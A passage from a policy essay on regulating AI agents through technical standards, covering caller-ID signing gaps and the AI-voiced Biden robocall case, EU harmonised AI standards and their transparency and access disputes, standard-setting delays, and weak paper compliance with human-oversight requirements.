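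The system also has gaps. Older phone equipment can't carry the signatures, and Congress exempted it from the main deadline. TransNexus, which sells caller authentication software, found that only about 40% of the calls it tracked in late 2024 still had a signature on arrival. A fraudster can also rent a real number and get a good rating for it.

In January 2024, before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure. Lingo Telecom had signed them with an A rating, vouching for the number. The signature did not expose the deception in advance, but the rating became part of the FCC's case against Lingo, which the company later paid $1 million to settle.

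A mandate for signed approvals between agents could work in a similar way. It would overcome companies' reluctance to go first, and a travel company that signed false approvals would leave evidence against itself. One agent that couldn't pass the signature on would break the chain, as older phone equipment does.

### Private bodies and public rules

Critics object that citing a private standard lets unelected experts write public law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, took this complaint about the AI Act to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the standards work and asked the European Commission to disclose whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it had told the group it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

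The objection has legal weight because the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission answered that it controls both ends of the process, since it requests each standard and decides whether to cite it. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work without a vote, and member states or the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standard setting, also contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

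The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November made no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). But two days later, the Ombudsman announced a request for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission's defence is convincing for questions such as how to format a log. It is weaker for when a person must approve an agent's action, because answering that means choosing who should bear inconvenience and risk. The Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. A legislature that cares about approval should therefore decide in the statute which actions need it, and leave the message format to engineers.

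People may also have to pay to read the rules. They must buy EN 18286 before they can download it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Standards organisations say that sales fund their work, but courts have become less sympathetic. The EU's highest court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards to two non-profit groups (Euronews, 2024). In 2023 an American appeals court allowed a non-profit to post standards that had been incorporated into law. Legislators would largely avoid this problem if they relied on MCP, A2A or the IETF's documents, which anyone can read for free.

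Delay is a more serious problem for agents. The Commission made its first request 18 months before Anthropic released MCP, and took 41 months from that request to cite a standard. Skipping the final vote saves time but removes a chance to correct the text. California avoided much of this delay by writing a duty to honour privacy signals before Global Privacy Control existed. A legislature could likewise require, from a fixed date, evidence of approval for certain payments, and accept any format that met a few published conditions.

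Firms may also comply on paper without making anyone safer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them. They may defer to an algorithm's bad recommendation or override a good one. A company could satisfy an auditor with a trained supervisor and a stop button, even if the supervisor approves 2,000 decisions a day.

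The Defense Department had a similar problem when its suppliers graded themselves against NIST's guideline. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. An outside consultant later put it at −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle claims that it had misled the government. The department has begun to phase in independent assessments. An assessor could test human approval by mixing plainly bad requests with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones the supervisor refuses.
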